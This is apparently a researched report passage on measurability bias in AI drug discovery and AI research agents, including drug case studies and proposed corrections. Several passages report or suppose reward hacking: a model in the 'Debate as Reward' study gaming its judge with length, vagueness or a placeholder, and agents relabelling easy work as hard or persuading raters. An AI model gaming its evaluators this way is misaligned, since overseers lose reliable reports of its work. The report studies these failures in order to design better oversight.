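| Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024 | 21 of 24 succeeded | 4 of 10 succeeded | About 50% in Phase I and 40% in Phase II |
| PitchBook | 80–90% | 40% | 40–65% in Phase I and 29% in Phase II |
| IQVIA, 2026 | 75% | About the same as similar companies | Substantially lower in Phase I |

The conventional figures in the first row come from ProMarket's account of the BCG analysis. They differ from PitchBook's, so whether AI-originated drugs do better in Phase II depends on which industry average is right. Like the BCG analysis, PitchBook bases its Phase II figure for AI-originated drugs on only ten completed trials, possibly the same ten. Four successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate from about 12% to 74%. If the true rate were 29%, at least four of ten drugs would still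 succeed about a third of the time.

IQVIA's comparison is fairer because it sets AI-enabled programmes against others at companies of the same type and size, and its analysts checked that each programme involved AI. Roland cautions that the group is small and that too few drugs have completed Phase III to analyse. Industry-wide success rates did not change from the previous year.

AI may have improved molecules more than the choice of targets, which would explain the results. Success in Phase I depends largely on the molecule's properties, such as how quickly the liver breaks it down and whether it damages healthy tissue. Chemists have decades of laboratory data on such properties, so software can optimise them. Phase II tests whether acting on the target treats the disease, and there is far less data on that. But choosing familiar targets would also raise the Phase I success rate, because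 earlier drugs have shown that people can tolerate interference with those targets.

Some AI-originated drugs have failed even in early trials. PharmaVoice reports that Verge Genomics used AI to identify a treatment for the nerve disease ALS, but the treatment did not get beyond Phase I. According to IntuitionLabs, the software company Schrödinger stopped testing its drug SGR-2921 in August 2025 after two deaths related to the treatment.

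### Familiar targets and new ones

Most AI programmes in IQVIA's comparison seem to use existing biological knowledge to choose a target. Roland reports that the largest share used AI to design a molecule, typically for a known target, while fewer used it to find the target. *From Lab to Clinic* shows the same few targets recurring in the pipelines of six AI companies. These targets include PD-1 and PD-L1, proteins that several established cancer drugs block.

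BCG's *AI Drug Discovery*, an older analysis of 24 AI companies, found that more than 60% of their disclosed targets were enzymes. Many were kinases, which switch other proteins on or off and already have many drugs. But detailed information was available for only about a quarter of the programmes, and companies have more reason to keep unusual targets secret, so the true share of familiar targets could be lower.

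*Computer-aided drug discovery* attributes the large number of AI programmes in cancer mainly to the wealth of data on kinases, and reports no sign that AI works better for cancer than for other diseases. This resembles the streetlight effect. But cancer causes a great deal of illness and death, so concentrating on it is not necessarily a mistake.

Conventional companies also concentrate on familiar targets. L.E.K. Consulting's *Is Biopharma Doing Enough to Advance Novel Targets?* (2026) found that 37 targets, about 2% of the total, accounted for a quarter of drug-target pairings in development at the end of 2024. The number of new targets entering development fell from about 110 in 2020 to about 30 in 2024, even though the number of drugs in development kept growing. Drug developers had not pursued about 55% of the 4,500 human proteins that a drug could plausibly act on, which resembles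 the neglect of little-studied genes.

The decline coincided with the spread of AI, but the data cover the whole industry, and L.E.K. Consulting attributes the decline to growing caution among companies and investors. The data also exclude about half of the drugs in development because their targets were unspecified or not applicable, and some recent programmes may not have disclosed a target yet. L.E.K. Consulting expects AI to help companies take on new targets by reducing the risk early. Testing that expectation would require comparing the targets of AI companies with those of similar conventional companies working on the same diseases.

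When companies crowd onto the same target, they neglect other targets and also share the risk that theirs is the wrong one. *AI in Drug Discovery* reports that the AI company Exscientia stopped a programme on a target called A2A after a competitor's data suggested limited effectiveness.

### Rentosertib and the search for a new target

Rentosertib, from Insilico Medicine, is the most advanced drug for which AI both chose the target and designed the molecule. It treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, in which scar tissue gradually fills the lungs. Untreated patients live for a median of two to three years after diagnosis, and existing drugs only slow the disease.

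*A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* (Ren, Aliper and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team used the company's software to search for a drug target. They gave it data from patients' tissue, maps of interactions between proteins, and text from publications, trials and grant applications. Several algorithms ranked genes by how promising they looked. The team then restricted the search to kinases that were relatively new as targets and that a small molecule could plausibly block, and a kinase called TNIK ranked first.

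The novelty filter steered the software away from familiar targets, which shows that designers can instruct a system to look beyond them. But the other filters removed every protein that was not a kinase or was hard to reach with a small molecule, however important it might be. TNIK was new only in that nobody had studied it as a treatment target for this disease. Chemists had already made molecules that block it and published its structure with two of them attached, and biologists had linked it to several processes that drive scarring.

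Ren and colleagues had validated their method by training it on data from before a cutoff date and checking whether it predicted the targets that drug companies took up later. Khosrowi's objection to predicted importance applies, because a system can pass this test by learning what attracts companies to a target, including convenience. Ren and colleagues' software does correct for one related bias, the tendency of network methods to favour genes with many known connections.

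The first molecules bound TNIK tightly, but liver extracts broke them down too fast and they dissolved poorly. Optimising for binding alone would have missed both problems. After redesign, the chosen molecule halved TNIK's activity at a concentration of 31 nanomolar (billionths of a mole per litre). It reduced signs of scarring in human lung cells and also worked in mice and rats. The project took about 18 months from the search for a target to the choice of a drug candidate. Such timelines can be misleading. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* notes that critics objected to the widely quoted timeline for an earlier AI-designed kinase inhibitor because it left out the time spent developing the model.

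Insilico then tested the drug in 71 patients in China for 12 weeks. The main endpoint was safety, but the trial also measured forced vital capacity, the most air a person can breathe out after a deep breath. According to Fierce Biotech's *Insilico's AI-designed med tied to respiratory health improvements*, patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98.4 mL, while those on placebo lost 62.3 mL. *The Shared Pathological Niche in Pulmonary Fibrosis*, a review article, puts the placebo loss at 20.3 mL, which reduces the difference between the groups from 161 mL to 119 mL.

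Either difference would matter to patients if it were real, but the trial was small. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that the trial divided patients equally among three dosing schedules and a placebo, so each group had about 18 people. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 200 mL, the difference between two groups of that size would have a standard error of about 67 mL. If the drug had no effect, a difference of at least 119 mL in either direction would then occur by chance about one time in 13.

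Lung capacity is also a proxy for survival, and 12 weeks is a short time to measure it over. Fierce Biotech mentions two other drugs for the same disease whose developers measured lung capacity after 52 weeks. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that it had treated the first patient in a Phase III trial, which should provide much stronger evidence. But a successful trial would not fully validate the choice of target, because Ren and colleagues found that the molecule also inhibits several other kinases involved in scarring.

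### REC-994 and the limits of cell images

Recursion's drug candidate REC-994 came from a screen for treatments for cerebral cavernous malformations, which are clusters of abnormal blood vessels in the brain that can bleed. Chris Gibson, later Recursion's chief executive, and colleagues at the University of Utah switched off a gene linked to the disease in human blood-vessel cells, photographed the cells, and used software to search for compounds that made them look healthy again. In 2015 they reported that they had screened about 2,100 compounds and that two of them, including the one that became REC-994, cut the lesions in mice by about half.

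Recursion tested REC-994 in a Phase II trial with 62 patients in three groups. *Recursion's REC-994* (2025), by the patient organisation Alliance to Cure Cavernous Malformation, reports that after 12 months, total lesion volume had shrunk in 50% of the patients on the higher dose and 28% of those on placebo. With about 20 people per group, this is a difference of four or five patients. The lower dose did about as well as the placebo.

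Patients did not clearly feel better. Recursion (2025) described promising signals in the brain scans and on a disability scale, but BioSpace's *Recursion Reports Thin Mid-Stage Efficacy Data for Rare Brain Disease Therapy* noted that outcomes reported by patients and physicians had not improved. The company continued to treat and monitor patients in an extension, but the earlier trends disappeared, and patients who switched from placebo to the higher dose showed no promising trend either. According to Global Genes, the results were indistinguishable from the natural course of the disease. Recursion ended the programme in May 2025.

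The drug had done well on three convenient measurements in a row (the appearance of cells, lesions in mice and early trends in brain scans) but did not bring patients a lasting benefit. One failure can't show that cell images are a poor guide, since most drugs that enter Phase II fail. To judge the method, researchers would need to compare how often many drugs chosen from images later succeed with how often drugs chosen in other ways do.

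The programme is also a counterexample to the idea that automated tests draw companies away from neglected diseases. A quick test on cells made the disease easier to work on, and the programme produced the first company-sponsored Phase II trial completed for this condition, which had no approved drug. In *REC-994 Assets Transferred*, the patient organisation reports that it took over development in May 2026 and will study the trial's data and samples to see whether some patients responded.

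### What agents chose for themselves

Researchers at Insilico and Recursion had decided how their software would search, but three recent projects gave language-model agents more freedom. Google's Co-Scientist is a group of agents that propose, criticise and refine hypotheses. Robin also analyses experimental results and suggests what to do next. *When AI Starts Suggesting What Scientists Should Test Next* (Thakur, 2026) describes the papers on both systems, which *Nature* published in May 2026. *AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes the third project, the yeast laboratory at Chalmers.

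| System | What people chose | What the system chose | What the experiments measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-Scientist | A type of leukaemia, and which proposals to test | Existing drugs and other compounds that might treat it | Effects on four lines of leukaemia cells |
| Robin | An eye disease, dry macular degeneration | A way to treat it, follow-up experiments and possible drugs | Behaviour and gene activity of retinal cells |
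| Chalmers laboratory | Yeast, the background data and the research priorities | Specific questions and experiments | Growth and chemistry of yeast cultures |

Co-Scientist's leukaemia proposals were tested on cells, which limits what the results can establish. One compound, KIRA6, was most active against one of the four leukaemia cell lines and less active against two others. The researchers included a non-cancerous line to check whether a compound acts specifically on cancer cells. But tests on cells in a dish can't show whether a drug reaches the bone marrow at a safe dose or whether patients live longer. In a separate study of liver scarring, researchers used organoids, small clusters of several cell types that reproduce some features of an organ. Two of three drugs from one class that Co-Scientist had recommended reduced scarring in the organoids. Organoids are more realistic than a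 dish of cells, but they still differ greatly from a patient.

Robin had more influence over what to measure. It proposed treating the disease by helping cells at the back of the eye absorb and break down debris. Biologists can measure this in cultured cells within days, while the disease damages sight over years. If the damage mainly begins elsewhere, such as in the immune system, these experiments would not reveal it. Robin may have picked the mechanism because it was the most promising, or because it was easy to test in a dish. Its developers could find out by repeating the search with different equipment available and checking whether Robin still favours the same mechanism.

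Robin's next step is evidence that it doesn't simply favor whatever raises a score. Besides suggesting more compounds to screen after the first experiments, it recommended measuring gene activity in the treated cells to find out why one compound had an effect. The measurements showed increased activity of a gene that helps cells get rid of fats, which was a clue to the mechanism but not proof of it. Robin then identified two more candidates, including ripasudil, which increased the same gene's activity.

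The Chalmers system was limited to yeast, which grows quickly and which biologists already know very well. It started from the yeast genome, yeast metabolism and earlier studies. For biomedical research in general, Zitnik and colleagues envisage scientists choosing which experiments to pursue while AI keeps a record linking each result to its hypothesis. In all three projects, people chose the field before the agents made any choices, so the results can't show whether agents would avoid a disease that is hard to study.

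### Binding and therapeutic effect

OpenAI's protein designs show that an agent can make progress on binding, the easiest laboratory measurement, without answering the medical question. *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, reported that the company's general-purpose models could design new proteins that bind to chosen targets. Specialised models helped supply sequences and choose candidates. About 11% of the designs bound their targets in laboratory tests, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*, UA.News's summary of a report in *Nature*.

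For many purposes, 11% is already enough. If each design had an independent 11% chance of binding, a laboratory that tested 40 would have a 99% chance of finding at least one that does. Raising the rate to 50% would save most of those tests but add only one percentage point to the chance of ending up with a binder. (In practice the rate varies between targets, so better designs could still make a large difference for difficult ones.)

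To help patients, a molecule that binds to its target must also change what the target does, reach it inside the body and avoid causing harm. Above all, the target has to matter in the disease. If the chance of that is 10% and any binder meets the other requirements, a laboratory with a 99% chance of finding a binder has a 9.9% chance of helping patients. A perfect designer would raise this to 10%. Better evidence about targets would raise it to 19.8% if it led the laboratory to one with a 20% chance of mattering. A benchmark that scores only binding does not measure the quality of that evidence.

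### Are early tests just rational filters?

Drug developers have good reason to use quick early tests: almost every candidate fails, and it is wasteful to find this out in animals or patients. Suppose one compound in 1,000 would work, and an animal study costs $10,000 per compound. Testing all 1,000 in animals would cost $10 million. Screening them first with a $10 biochemical test that passes the useful compound and 1% of the others would leave about 11 for animal studies, and the two stages together would cost about $120,000.

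The defence is weaker if the filter often rejects useful compounds. A binding test, for example, would reject useful compounds that work through a different target. Scannell and Bosley's calculation also suggests that a more predictive filter can be worth more than a much larger set of candidates. And a filter only helps a company choose among answers to a question it has already picked.

Whether a filter exists can still influence which question a company picks. If a second disease has no biochemical test, the same search costs 83 times as much. A company that prefers the first disease may be weighing value against cost correctly. It shows measurability bias if the second disease is important enough to justify the higher cost, or if a test for that disease would have been worth the cost of developing and the company never considered it.

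Records of approved and failed drugs can't settle whether automated drug discovery neglects important questions that are hard to measure, because they leave out projects that nobody started. Researchers would need to see which diseases and targets companies considered and rejected, with the estimated cost of each project. They could measure need by disease burden and judge a target's promise by human genetic evidence, which doesn't depend on whether a laboratory has a convenient test for the target.

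Researchers could then follow companies before and after they automate their early tests, and compare them with similar companies that do not. If automation displaces better questions, companies that automate should move away from diseases that lack a good laboratory test by more than the change in costs justifies. They should also spend most of their savings on further screening, even where a trial in patients or a better model of the disease would be worth more. If the tests act only as filters, the savings should instead allow companies to take on more difficult diseases, and the share of valuable but hard-to-test projects they reject should stay the same or fall.

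## Trials of ways to correct the bias

A correction helps only if it changes whatever causes the neglect. If an agent neglects hard-to-measure questions because it gets no credit for them, a better search rule won't help. Extra credit won't help either if the agent's search never reaches those questions. The table groups the main corrections by what they change. Researchers have tested few of them on AI agents, and apparently none in an experiment that measured the bias itself.

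| What changes | Correction | Evidence so far | Main cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search rule | Early measurements in unexplored regions | Simulated without an agent | Measurements that find nothing | Too many regions to cover |
| Credit horizon | Commitment periods with regular reviews | Tested on AI agents, on one task | Supervision, and time spent on failing ideas | Agents commit to easy questions |
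| Credit horizon | Rewards for long-term results | Tested on people only | Slow feedback | Too few rewards to learn from |
| Objective | Ratings of importance | Related ratings tested in training | Expert time | Agents learn to persuade the rater |
| Objective | List of unmeasured properties | Proposed | A few hours of expert time | The list becomes a formality |
| Portfolio | Fixed share for hard or neglected questions | Tried on people, proposed for agents | Easy answers forgone | Agents relabel easy work as hard |
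| Cost of measurement | New instruments, reagents and data | Tried on people only | Often millions of dollars | Credit still goes to easy questions |
| Record of choices | Registration of hypotheses before testing | Proposed; a related method tested on language models | Small for agents | Missing entries |

### Searching the gaps first

Cang proposes a two-stage search to help agents that miss a hidden feature. The agent first spreads its experiments across the widest unmeasured intervals. It then concentrates on any region where a result clearly differs from what its current equations predict.

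Each stage of the two-stage plan has some support. Interval bisection, run without an agent, reached the hidden peak by the sixth of 12 rounds in 30 of 32 trials. In 16 of the 19 trials where Claude Sonnet 5.5 got a strong reading from the peak, its leading equation soon included a peak. But Cang has not yet given an agent the plan, so nobody knows whether an agent would follow it or solve more trials with it.

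The number of measurements needed rises steeply with the number of inputs. The peak covered 7% of one input's range, so 14 evenly spaced measurements would be certain to hit it. If a feature were that narrow in all three inputs, the same guarantee would take about 2,700 measurements. Most laboratories could therefore search only some of the gaps. The rule also leaves the research question unchanged, so it can't help an agent that is working on the wrong one.

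### Making agents stay with a question

Du and Chung tested commitment periods in Station, using the supervisor agent and periodic reviews described earlier. An agent must submit a proposal explaining why a serious human researcher would care about its chosen direction. The supervisor checks the agent's progress every 10 steps but may not suggest topics. During the commitment period, it rejects almost every request to change direction, even after negative results, unless the work has become impossible. GPT-5.5 writes all the reviews, whatever model the agent runs on. A review might address whether the agent gave up on a whole method after one failed run or has been producing minor analyses to look busy.

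Du and Chung tested removing both the supervisor and the reviews on one task, and agents recovered fewer findings without them. After 72% of 92 reviews, agents ran experiments that deepened or checked their existing direction. There is no comparable figure for agents that had no reviews, so this doesn't show that the reviews caused agents to continue in the same direction.

The supervisor can't run experiments, so one of the six agents does no research. A more serious weakness is that a commitment protects easy questions as well as hard ones, and the supervisor has instructions to approve most first proposals. Du and Chung acknowledge that their additions don't necessarily discourage work such as improving memory performance in recurrent networks. Commitment periods should therefore help agents that drop ambitious ideas after one small test more than they help agents that choose an easy question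 at the start.

Rewarding agents for long-term results would directly address which questions they choose. The evidence for this comes from people, mainly the elite biologists with long, flexible appointments, and may not carry over to training agents. With 1,000 agent-days of computing, a developer can score 1,000 one-day projects but only 20 50-day projects, which gives an agent very little to learn from. Intermediate scores would provide more feedback, but each is another proxy that an agent can exploit.

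### Rewarding importance, and how agents could game it

Developers could reward an agent for choosing questions that experts or other AI models rate as important, but the agent might learn to argue that easy work is important.

Station suggests that asking for a justification isn't enough. Its proposals had to include one, but when a co-author rated some of them, most received low scores.

Even a fairly accurate rater can reward the wrong behaviour if easy proposals take little effort to write. Suppose a rater accepts 80% of important, hard proposals and 10% of easy ones presented as important. If an agent can write 20 easy proposals in the time it takes to develop one hard one, it gets two acceptances on average from the easy ones and 0.8 from the hard one. Developing the hard proposal leads to more acceptances only if the rater accepts fewer than 4% of the easy ones or the operator limits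 the number of submissions.

Salimi, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Debate as Reward*, trained a small language model to propose solutions to questions taken from published machine-learning papers. A larger model acted as judge and gave a reward if the proposal matched the method in the paper's abstract. During training, the small model learned to game the judge in several ways, such as writing at great length or staying vague. In the most striking case, it wrote a placeholder where the idea should have been. The judge, which had been given the question and the abstract, filled in the missing idea itself and then rewarded the proposal for matching the abstract.

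Salimi and colleagues tried more than fifty versions of the judge's instructions before replacing the single judge with two analysts that debate each proposal and an evaluator that decides. On 177 examples labelled by seven experts, the share of rewarded proposals that deserved their reward rose from 85% with the single judge to 100% with the final design. This is good evidence that a better judge can stop known tricks. But the team used the same examples to compare designs, which probably makes the final design look better than it is, and a model trained against that design for longer might find new tricks. The judge's task was also much easier than rating importance, because it only had to compare a proposal with an existing abstract.

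Language models are less reliable when they have no such reference. *Think-Probe-Respond* (2026) found that their reasoning about the novelty of research ideas often resembles human reasoning, but that their final ratings lean towards medium novelty. A judge that rates this way gives an agent little reason to attempt anything ambitious. The paper's method reads a judgement from the model's internal activations and feeds it back before the model answers, which improved performance by 22% over strong alternatives. Developers can use the method only if they have access to those activations, and the paper tested it only on machine-learning ideas.

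Operators could reduce the effect of an agent's persuasion by showing experts a one-sentence version of each question, without the agent's argument or cost estimate. This would take experts' time, and they might still disagree, as the safety researchers in *TASTE* often did.

A simpler change to the objective is to list the properties that a campaign won't measure. Before the campaign starts, the team writes down everything the final product or answer needs, marks what won't be measured, and estimates whether each omission could change which candidate looks best. A team searching for battery electrolytes, for example, would list stability at the electrodes. The list takes little time to write, but it changes nothing unless someone has the authority to delay or redirect the campaign in response. An agent that writes its own list could also fill it with harmless omissions.

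### Finding questions in conflicting evidence

In *Evidence-Based Scientific Question Discovery*, Mao (2026) looked for questions in published results that conflict, rather than asking a judge what seems important. Mao first applied the method to the atmospheres of planets around other stars, collecting 2,512 papers from before 2021. A language model extracted 353 claims from the abstracts of 100 of these papers. Software then paired claims from different papers about the same planet and topic, which produced 161 possible conflicts.

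A human reviewer checked 16 of the top-ranked pairs and found only one real contradiction. Two teams had measured winds on the same planet, one at about 8 kilometres per second and the other at about 1.7. In 11 of the other pairs, the claims supported or complemented each other. The framework generated 11 candidate questions from the contradiction, three weaker conflicts and seven conclusions that rested on a single dataset. The reviewer merged two of the questions and rewrote three, leaving ten.

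The framework ranks questions by the score

0.35S + 0.25T + 0.20F + 0.10N + 0.10G

where S is significance, T is the strength of the conflict, F is feasibility, N is novelty and G is the expected gain in information. A language model judges significance, but it can give at most 7.5 points to a question based on a single dataset, compared with 10 for a confirmed contradiction.

Mao also reports feasibility separately, so that plentiful data do not push a question above a real contradiction. But feasibility still makes up a fifth of the main score. A five-point advantage in feasibility adds 1 point to the total, more than the 0.875 between the highest and lowest limits on significance. The wind contradiction, which scored 6.9 for feasibility, came second by 0.005 points. The leading question scored 9.1 for feasibility, and astronomers could study it with 2,643 existing spectra from the Hubble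 telescope. If the main score used those feasibility figures, the contradiction would have led by about 0.4 points without them.

To test the questions, Mao collected 1,891 papers from 2021 to 2026 and had a language model judge what had become of each question. The model judged that later research had answered two, partly addressed seven, raised one without resolving it and ignored none. The framework's most impressive question cast doubt on a 2017 report of unusually little water in a planet's atmosphere, and reanalyses in 2025 found a normal amount.

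This test counts a question as a failure if everyone ignored it, so it repeats past neglect, as do other comparisons with later literature. In 1991, a system that recommended only the human genes already in the literature would have done well on such a test. Mao acknowledges that an ignored question may be valuable and that an obvious one scores well.

The result is also weak evidence that the framework beats simpler methods. Mao points out that heavily cited claims tend to concern planets that astronomers already observe intensively, and that the search for later papers targeted those same planets. The trial included no comparison with questions from another source, such as authors' suggestions for future work. Ten successes out of ten are consistent with a true success rate as low as 69%. Some knowledge of later research may also have leaked into the questions, since one edited question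 asks whether observations by the James Webb telescope, launched in late 2021, confirmed earlier predictions.

The refuted water result is more convincing than the overall count, because the framework picked out a specific published claim that later turned out to be wrong. A larger test could compare the number of such cases it finds with the number that other methods find. Experts could also rate any questions that nobody took up, which would show whether the framework can find important questions that a field neglects.

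### Setting money aside for neglected questions

An organisation can also reserve some of its resources for experiments that could overturn the assumptions behind the rest of its programme, as DeBardeleben proposes for large facilities. Otherwise, each project may look reasonable even though they all rest on the same mistaken assumption.

In the earlier example with a budget of 100, if the operator of the agent with a credit limit reserves 40 units for the hard question, the total value rises from 220 to 300. The reserve displaces forty minor questions worth 40 altogether, so it raises the total value as long as the hard question, worth 400, has more than a 10% chance of success. An agent could get around the rule by describing easy work as hard or by running an easy experiment in a way that uses more of the budget, so someone other than the agent should decide which questions qualify.

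Funders have tried to correct this bias among human researchers. *Illuminating the Druggable Genome Program* (Sharma, 2024) describes a US National Institutes of Health (NIH) scheme that spent $96.5 million from 2014 to 2023 on three families of proteins that drugs often target. It focused on proteins in these families that had few or no publications or no standard NIH research grant. The scheme paid for laboratory materials and a public database, and made 98 small awards for work on more than 120 neglected proteins. These awards had led to more than 60 publications by early 2024. One project found that a little-known protein plays a role in inflammation, and the researchers then worked with a company on a possible treatment for a skin disease.

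Sharma reports growing interest in these protein families but gives no comparison with similar proteins outside the scheme. Attention to human proteins in general has barely become more even. *A longitudinal analysis of function annotations of the human proteome* (Phan, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) measured inequality in publications on a scale where 0 means equal attention to every protein and values near 1 mean that a few receive almost all of it. Inequality fell from 0.87 in 2013 to 0.85 in 2022. Such schemes have therefore done little to change the overall pattern, though this isn't a fair test of a scheme that covered only a small share of proteins.

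Naming the neglected topics seems to matter, since Stoeger and colleagues found that NIH grants for exploratory or innovative research reproduced the usual imbalance, with 5% of genes accounting for half of the publications. But moving scientists to named topics is expensive. An early version of Myers's study, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), estimated that even a modest change of direction required a fourfold increase in funding, or an extra $1 million a year. As noted earlier, more productive applicants may offset this cost.

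An AI agent needs only a new instruction to change topic, at least for work on a computer. A reserve should therefore be cheaper to run with agents than with people, though nobody seems to have tested one.

### Making neglected genes easier to study

Richardson and colleagues built a free program, Find My Understudied Genes, to help biologists notice neglected genes before they decide what to follow up. A user enters the genes that an experiment flagged and filters them, for instance to find genes that are well known in general but unstudied in a particular disease. The program shows how much researchers have published on the genes that pass and on the original list, so users can see whether their filters favour famous genes.

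The developers report that an early version of the program pointed them to Sfpq, a gene nobody had studied in ageing. Cells need it to copy long genes into RNA, and it becomes less active as mice age. The team therefore predicted that long genes in general become less active with age, and data from several species supported this. Two other groups published the same finding within about three months, which makes it more credible but also suggests that biologists could reach it without the program.

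No trial has compared scientists who use the program with scientists who don't. The program could reinforce the bias, because users can filter for genes with convenient laboratory supplies. Richardson and colleagues suggest a different experiment, in which papers would mention randomly chosen flagged genes in their abstracts to see whether other scientists then study those genes.

*Underexplored Molecular Mechanisms of Toxicity* used the program's publication counts for 19,243 genes to class those with fewer than 200 publications as underexplored. An AI agent could use the same counts to avoid ranking genes by fame, but this too is untested.

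Researchers who find a neglected gene may still lack the materials to study it. According to *The era of high-quality chemical probes*, scientists can study only 795 human proteins with small molecules that meet minimal standards, and developing another such molecule costs more than $2 million on average. At that price, developing one for each of the other 18,000 or so proteins would cost about $36 billion. Target 2035, an international initiative, aims to provide such a molecule, an antibody or a similar tool for every human protein. Shared predictions, such as AlphaFold's, can cost far less per protein. But AlphaFold's release shifted basic research and didn't have a similar effect on early drug research, so lowering the cost of one measurement may leave later obstacles in place.

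### Registering hypotheses before testing them

Bisht and colleagues propose that AI systems enter every hypothesis in a public, machine-readable register before they run a simulation or laboratory test. Clinical trials already have a similar requirement. If an agent tests 1,000 false hypotheses with a 5% error rate, about 50 will appear to succeed. A register would let readers see the other 950 as well. The failures could also help train later systems, and the register would show when many agents are pursuing the same idea.

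*Reproducibility* (2025) reports that registration can mean more stress and longer projects for people, though researchers generally recommend it. An agent can register a hypothesis automatically with almost no effort. Bisht and colleagues acknowledge that it would be difficult to get everyone to agree on one register and comply with it.

The closest test concerns how researchers analyse data with language models. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) tested a procedure in which researchers fix their method in advance and then run it on the first suitable model released afterwards, so they can't adjust the method until that model gives the answer they want. This reduced false findings, but on four of the six models released later, at least one manipulated setup still produced a false finding.

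Registration would not correct measurability bias by itself, because an agent can register only easy questions. Requiring a precise prediction could even discourage agents from pursuing questions that have no clear test yet. Registration would be more useful if agents also recorded the questions they rejected, with the expected value and cost of each. DeBardeleben recommends that automated laboratories keep records of rejected and failed proposals. If agents report their reasons for rejecting questions accurately, such records would provide the evidence about projects that were never started that studies of drug discovery lack.

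### A checklist for reviewing an agent's research agenda

1. Find out who chose the question and the quantity to optimise. If people did, retraining the agent won't change either.
2. Ask for the questions the agent rejected, with its estimates of their value and cost.
3. Have an expert rate the chosen and rejected questions without seeing the agent's arguments or cost estimates.
4. List what matters but has no measurement, and ask whether any item could change the ranking of candidates.
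5. Check the proxy against the real outcome for at least a few candidates, including some that scored badly.
6. Look for large unmeasured regions, and compare the agent's search with random or evenly spaced measurements.
7. For each ambitious idea the agent dropped, check whether its test was large enough to detect a real effect.
8. If money or time is left over, ask which harder measurement it could have paid for.
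9. Rerun the agent's choice with equal prices or a later deadline. If it then picks harder questions, check whether the original price or deadline justified passing them over.
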